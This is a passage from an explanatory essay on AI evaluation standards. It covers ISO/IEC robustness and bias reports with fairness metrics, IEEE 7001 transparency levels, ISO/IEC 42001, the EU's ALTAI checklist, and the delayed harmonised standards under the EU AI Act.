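| Methods | How they work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Measure performance on chosen data as conditions change | Accuracy falls from 98% in clear weather to 91% in fog |
| Formal | Prove that a property holds for every input in a defined range | No change in brightness of up to 5% alters the answer on 80% of the test images |
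| Empirical | Observe the system in use and apply expert judgment | Engineers ride in a test car for a month and find the model's behaviour satisfactory |

The statistical methods use ordinary performance measures for classification and for interpolation (estimating a number, such as a distance), and compare the results under different conditions. The formal methods include looking for the "maximum stable space", the largest region around an input in which the model's answer stays the same. The certificates used against adversarial examples prove that this region is at least a certain size. The empirical methods include field trials and benchmarking. Their results may not be reproducible, because two groups of engineers could judge the same month of test driving differently. The report presents the three groups of methods as complementary, since none assesses robustness as a whole.

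The workflow has six steps: state the goals and metrics, plan the tests, run them, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the system has met the goals. If it hasn't, the tester returns to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This is sensible if the first test was badly designed, but it also lets a vendor change the metric until the model passes. Stakeholders may approve the criteria at the start, which gives some protection if somebody records what they approved.

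Under the statistical methods, a robustness property consists of one or more thresholds that the metrics must meet on test data. The report leaves the thresholds to the user because organisations and situations differ. For example, whether a fall to 91% in fog is acceptable depends on whether the car also has a map of speed limits. A buyer who reads that a vendor has followed the report's workflow therefore still doesn't know how robust the model is.

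### TR 24027: bias

The third report, ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021), changed the definition of bias that the committee had published eighteen months earlier. TR 24028 had defined bias as "favouritism towards some things, people or groups over others". The new definition covers any systematic difference in the treatment of objects, people or groups, whether harmful or not. The report instead mentions favouritism when describing fairness, as something a fair outcome is not based on.

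The new definition is closer to how engineers use the word. A classifier has to treat some inputs differently from others, so it can't work without bias in this sense. ISO/IEC (2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that keeps mistaking mailboxes for fire hydrants, a bias that does no harm if the car avoids both equally well. It also notes that a hiring system that favours one sex is usually harmful, but a developer might add such a preference deliberately to offset past discrimination in the data. The drawback of the broader definition is that finding a bias no longer implies that anything is wrong. Somebody has to judge the effect in each use, since age may matter in choosing a patient's treatment but shouldn't matter in a job application.

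The report's chapter on assessment starts with the confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of correct and incorrect decision, and then covers four fairness metrics. To illustrate their usual definitions, suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay, and the bank approves 720 of them along with 40 who would default. In group B, 500 would repay, and the bank approves 450 of them along with 50 who would default.

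| Metric | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | Approval rate among those who would repay | 90% | 90% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | Approval rate among those who would default | 20% | 10% | No |
| Equalized odds | Both of the above | 90% and 20% | 90% and 10% | No |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate among all applicants | 76% | 50% | No |

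The bank could report the first metric and its critics the last. Better software would not necessarily settle the matter, because two of the metrics conflict. If *p* is the share of a group that would repay, *t* the approval rate among those people and *f* the approval rate among the rest, the group's overall approval rate is

*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs, the overall rates can then be equal only if *t* = *f*, which means the bank approves people who would default as readily as people who would repay. Equalized odds is also difficult to apply in practice because the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

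Listing the metrics gives testers a common vocabulary, but someone still has to choose a metric and decide how large a gap to tolerate. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) calls the guidance in TR 24027 valuable and actionable, especially when used with related standards, but notes that such a document can't include everything relevant and often refers readers to the scientific literature.

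### IEEE 7001: levels that an assessor can test

IEEE, the engineering association, went further on transparency. Its P7000 series deals with ethical questions in the design of technology, including privacy and algorithmic bias, and IEEE 7001 covers the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped draft the standard, argued in *IEEE P7001* that transparency can be measured and tested. The final version, *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), describes levels that let an assessor judge a system objectively.

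The standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 3 for users, the system must give a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done whenever the user asks. Even a good manual is not enough to meet this level. A care robot meets it if a patient can ask why it has entered her bedroom at eight in the evening and it answers that she hasn't taken her medicine.

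The test is simple because the assessor checks whether a feature is present, which takes less work than checking whether the robot's answer is true. The drafters' definition of transparency requires the information to be honest, but a robot could pass a quick check at level 3 with an explanation that has little to do with why it acted. NIST's four principles treat explanation and explanation accuracy as separate requirements.

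IEEE 7001 allows the required level to vary between systems. A hospital could specify level 3 for patients and a higher level for accident investigators, and an assessor could check the finished robot against both. The standard is still more useful to a buyer than a technical report, because two vendors who claim level 3 are claiming the same thing.

### Who shapes the standards?

Peter Cihon, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made an early case for taking this committee work seriously. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Cihon argued that international standards could help coordinate AI development across countries, build trust between states and between competing laboratories, and keep attention on safety in research as well as in products. Earlier standards had spread good practice in cybersecurity, environmental management and quality control. Once a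 standard exists, treaties, national laws, government purchasing and customers' demands can help spread it. In *AI & Global Governance* (2019), Cihon called standards a first step towards "guardrails" in the competition over AI.

Others preferred a central authority. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) counts Cihon's approach among the decentralised options and contrasts it with proposals for an international AI organisation. Standards had the advantage that the committees already existed, but Cihon acknowledged that markets don't do enough to encourage standards for basic research and other work far from any sale. Such work has no customer who can demand a certificate, as a hospital can from a robot's manufacturer.

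One worry about the committees is national rivalry. World Trade Organization rules generally expect governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country gains an advantage if its companies already work the way a standard describes. President Trump's 2019 order on AI called for standards that reflected American priorities. China hosted SC 42's first plenary meeting, in Beijing in 2018. The United States held the secretariat, while the chair, Wael Diab, worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

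Countries that can send experts to working groups for years have the most influence over a standard's draft, which already contains most of the important choices by the time members vote. Each country has one vote, so neither the United States nor China can pass a standard alone. Members also tend to agree. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) notes that members passed resolutions unanimously unless the text indicated otherwise.

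That is also the main objection to the role of companies. Employers often pay for experts' time and travel, which a large software company can afford more easily than a charity. Companies reply that their engineers know which tests are practical, and that vendors would ignore a standard written without them. This argument is strong for deciding how to calculate an error rate, but much weaker for deciding how large a gap between groups is acceptable, because the company doesn't bear most of the harm. Leaving thresholds to the user of the standard may be technically justified, but it also suits vendors, because it lets them set their own.

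Civil society groups have some access to SC 42. ISO lists 28 outside organisations in liaison with the committee, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which takes part only at working-group level. Liaison organisations can contribute to drafts but can't vote. Reading the results can also be expensive, since ISO charges 196 Swiss francs for TR 24028.

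This imbalance matters more when companies' preferences shape a standard that supports a law than when they shape a technical report that nobody has to follow. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* warns that the picture of standards as voluntary and led by industry becomes "murkier" when they touch on complex social issues. *Harmonising AI* (2021), an Oxford report, noted that the European Union's draft AI law relied on technical standards to achieve its goals, and that academics had so far paid little attention to this.

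Cihon's hopes for safety in the most advanced AI have been slower to come about. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats his 2019 observation that international work had focused on market efficiency and ethical concerns. It adds that people who call for standards in this area often don't say what kind they mean.

### From measuring systems to auditing organisations

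SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, decide what to monitor and how, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An independent auditor can then certify the organisation. The standard follows the same model as ISO's standards for quality and environmental management, two of the precedents that Cihon had cited.

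The certificate covers the organisation's process. Like compliance with NIST's Risk Management Framework, it doesn't report a measured property of any system. An auditor could certify a bank that allows a gap of 30 percentage points between groups' approval rates, provided the bank has assessed the risks, documented its reasons and checked the gap every month. The auditor could also fail a bank that has no gap but never checked for one.

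There is still good reason to audit the process, because models can change after they are tested. If a bank retrains its model every month, a test from January provides little evidence about the model it uses in June, whereas a working procedure for testing each new version covers both. But the procedure's value depends on the quality of its tests, so ISO/IEC 42001 increases the need for standard tests, which it does not supply.

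SC 42 has been filling that gap slowly. In December 2020 it had published six standards in all, and ISO now credits it with 58 that contribute to the United Nations' development goals. Several of the newer documents go beyond description. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), on robustness, sets out a methodology for using formal methods. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers the treatment of bias. It is a technical specification, a kind of document for subjects that are still developing, and India proposed to adopt it in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2025). The committee has also been working on ISO/IEC 42119, a series about testing AI, with a part planned on red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

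The early reports are still in use alongside these. European standards bodies adopted the robustness report unchanged in CEN-CENELEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), and Singapore adopted the bias report in 2026, according to Singapore Standards eShop's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026). Adoption makes the reports easier to cite in a contract, but they still lack thresholds.

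A standards body can set thresholds if it narrows the subject enough. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) describes an example, the Indian Telecommunication Engineering Centre's standard for rating the fairness of AI systems. The standard assesses a system in three steps, based on risk, and uses thresholds to identify unfair bias. It currently covers only supervised learning on tabular data, so it could apply to the bank's loan software but not to a chatbot that advises applicants.

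## The European Union's assessment list for trustworthy AI

The European Commission began with a set of questions for the organisations that build or use AI. In June 2018 it set up an independent panel, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, and on 8 April 2019 the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines held that trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and divided this into seven requirements. They also included a draft checklist. The group revised it over the following year into *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), which has questions on each requirement:

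| Requirement | Example of a question, in short |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Can someone stop the system safely? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Which attacks might work on it? |
| Privacy and data governance | Can people flag privacy problems? |
| Transparency | Do users know its error rates? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Can people with disabilities use it? |
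| Societal and environmental well-being | Could workers lose skills because of it? |
| Accountability | Can an independent third party audit it? |

NIST's plan of August 2019 did not include human oversight or the environment among its characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### The pilot

The Commission piloted the draft checklist from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 300 organisations had expressed interest by the time the pilot began, according to AIhub (2019), and the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* gives a final figure of more than 350 stakeholders. Participants could fill in one of two questionnaires, for technical and non-technical people, or share examples of good practice on an online forum. The group also planned 50 in-depth interviews to learn what difficulties organisations had in applying the list, according to the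 European Commission's *News from the AI HLEG* of October 2019.

The final document calls the feedback valuable but doesn't report what participants said or which questions changed as a result. The pilot was large for a consultation of this kind (NIST's draft plan drew 43 submissions), but the number of participants shows only that organisations were interested, not that the list made any system more trustworthy or that two teams would answer it the same way.

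### How the questions work

Most of the questions on robustness, transparency and bias take a yes or no answer. A few are open, such as how exposed the system is to cyberattacks, but the list provides no scale for the answer. One of the few questions that call for a quantity is how long the organisation will provide security updates.

Some questions concern evidence, such as whether the organisation monitors and documents the system's accuracy, and whether it has a quantitative analysis to test its definition of fairness. But an organisation can answer yes whatever the analysis found. The answers also don't add up to a score, because a yes can be good news (the team tested the system's security) or a warning (low accuracy could cause serious harm).

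Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs for recruiters, and two honest assessors who know the same facts fill in the list:

| Question, in short | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Did you red-team or penetration-test the system? | Yes, two of our engineers spent an afternoon trying to fool it | No, nobody independent has tried |
| Could low accuracy have damaging consequences? | No, a recruiter makes the final decision | Yes, recruiters rarely open the CVs at the bottom |
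| Are the data representative of where the system will run? | Yes, they come from 40 employers | No, 35 of the 40 are banks |
| Did you explain its decisions to the users? | Yes, recruiters see the main reason for each rank | No, rejected applicants see nothing |

The list's glossary leaves the disagreement about security testing unresolved. It describes a red team as an independent group, which favours B. But it defines a penetration test as an authorised simulated attack, and A could say the engineers' afternoon was one.

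The question about explanations has a more important ambiguity about who should receive them. According to the introduction to that part of the list, the people a decision affects should, as far as possible, get an explanation they understand, but the question itself mentions only "users", who in this case are the recruiters. A second question asks whether the organisation continuously surveys users on whether they understand the system's decisions. Like DARPA's satisfaction scale, such a survey measures only whether people feel they understand. Neither question covers whether the explanation matches how the software produced the ranking, which was one of NIST's four principles.

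On bias, the list asks whether the organisation uses a common definition of fairness, considered other definitions, consulted the communities affected, measures fairness by its chosen definition, and has mechanisms to ensure it. These are good questions, and the one about consultation addresses Jacobs and Wallach's worry that mathematics can hide a choice from the people it affects. But the list doesn't specify which definition to use, so a bank could answer yes to all five questions whether it equalised approval rates among creditworthy applicants or among all applicants.

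The glossary defines AI bias as systematic errors that "create unfair outcomes", so assessors must agree on what is unfair before they can agree on whether the software is biased. ISO/IEC's broader 2021 definition avoids this problem.

### What a checklist can do

The High-Level Expert Group on AI presented the list as an "initial approach" to evaluation rather than as a measuring instrument. It wanted the questions to prompt reflection, lead to action and shape the culture of organisations. It advised organisations to bring together designers, data scientists, front-line staff, lawyers and managers, and to choose or add questions to suit the system. It also told them to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights first, including whether it might discriminate against people or harm children.

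The questions have advantages over a metric. A team can use them before there is a model to test, when changes are easier to make. They also cover matters that an error rate leaves out, such as whether recruiters will rely on the ranking too much, how an applicant can challenge it, and whether the company should use such software at all. The group expected its requirements to conflict at times, and asked organisations to record the trade-offs they made and their reasons. These records can show that an organisation thought about a trade-off, which a metric of its size can't.

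However, people can only report what they know. In 2019, a face recognition company could have answered every question about bias honestly and favourably without knowing about the differences in false match rates between demographic groups that NIST reported that December. Measurement can show developers something they didn't know about their own system, and other people can repeat it. It also allows products to be compared, whereas two completed checklists may not contain the same questions.

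Self-assessment also gives a careless company little reason to be strict with itself. The list was not mandatory, and Inside Global Tech (2020) noted that companies had no self-certification scheme to signal that they followed it. A careful company therefore had no recognised way to show customers that its answers were better than a competitor's. The group's disclaimer offers no guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The list asks whether independent third parties can audit the system, which would help, but an auditor would still need something to measure.

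### What was missing for standards

In January 2020, after the pilot but before the final list, the Commission's own scientists had described that gap. *Robustness and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence* (Hamon, Junklewitz and Sanchez, 2020), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined what regulators would need before they could certify AI systems. It concluded that tools to guarantee that an AI system behaves correctly were "not yet available".

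They used the example of software that detects malicious files to explain the difficulty. Buyers want it never to classify a malicious file as harmless. Nobody can check this completely, because the possible malicious files include ones that no one has written yet, and there is no formal definition of what makes a file malicious. Testers can alter known malicious files in ways that keep them malicious and check that the software still catches them, but this provides evidence only about similar files. Mathematical proofs can cover every small change to a given file, but the methods did not yet work on large neural networks.

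Hamon and colleagues recommended that standards fill several gaps:

- **Tests of robustness.** A standard method should establish the conditions in which a model works, given its training data, its type and its use. One dataset is not enough. For images, for example, testers can add artificial snow, fog or motion blur to see when a model starts to fail.
- **A catalogue of known weaknesses.** NIST's draft terminology of October 2019 had sorted the kinds of attack. Hamon and colleagues also wanted fixes and real cases, since many machine learning engineers come from statistics and know little about ordinary cybersecurity.
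- **Records of how a system was built and tested.** These should include the methods and tools behind any performance figures.
- **Explanations that suit their audience.** A patient, an engineer and a certification body need different things, and an output that a researcher can interpret may not count as an explanation in medicine or law.

They proposed certifying systems through a risk assessment combined with extensive testing, including on data from outside the project. They also suggested that certificates could expire, because a system that keeps learning may behave very differently after a few updates. Where no safe technical solution existed for a critical use, they wanted people to supervise the system and make the final decision.

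They overstated what explanations can do when they wrote that a sound explanation guarantees that a model relies on real causes rather than chance patterns. An accurate explanation may show that the model relies on a chance pattern, such as the snow behind a bird.

### From questions to legal duties

The Commission proposed a law on AI in 2021, and the final AI Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Providers of these systems must meet requirements for risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps with the 2020 checklist, which was voluntary, but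 the Act's requirements are legally binding.

The Act doesn't specify how accurate or robust the software has to be. It relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a law. If a company follows one, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't must show another way that it complies. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, calls these standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance.

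The work falls to JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself create the presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, submits it for listing in the Official Journal.

JTC 21 can't just copy the early ISO/IEC reports, because they leave the thresholds to the user. If a harmonised standard did the same, a company might choose a weak threshold for its CV-screening software and still be presumed to comply with the law. If JTC 21 set the threshold, a committee of technical experts would in effect be deciding how many qualified applicants the software may wrongly reject. Elected politicians left that decision open, and someone would still have to make it even with the better test methods that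 Hamon and colleagues wanted.

### The delays

The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request with a new deadline of August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service last updated on 21 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC had already said in April 2025 that the standards would not be ready until 2026, as Euronews (2025) reported. A Commission spokesperson said then that the Commission might offer companies temporary alternatives.

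In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith attributed the delay partly to the number and complexity of the standards and the standards bodies' limited resources. JTC 21 also had to build consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees "in memory", and the Act contained requirements that existing international work did not cover. A smaller committee would be faster but would represent fewer of the people the standards affect. In October 2025, to speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in it to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

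One standard was ready by then. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the Official Journal had listed EN 18286:2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it concerns how an organisation works. A company that follows it is presumed to comply on quality management, but not on the accuracy or robustness of its CV software. The other standards were still in development in late October.

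The missing standards were one reason why the EU amended the Act in 2026, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. These are the main dates as of December 2026:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, and most rules on governance and penalties |
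| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring, credit and exams |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate |

By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It refers companies to a code of practice, which offers no presumption of conformity.

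Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the amendment was more cosmetic than real and only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change those demands. But JTC 21 also needed more time, and without standards companies would have had to guess what the demands meant. The delay hurts the people the Act is meant to protect, because someone rejected for a job by faulty software in early 2027 can't yet rely on the high-risk rules.

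The process also led to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the diversity of the experts in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026, Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Outsiders can better judge a threshold for hiring software if they know who proposed it and what evidence the committee considered.
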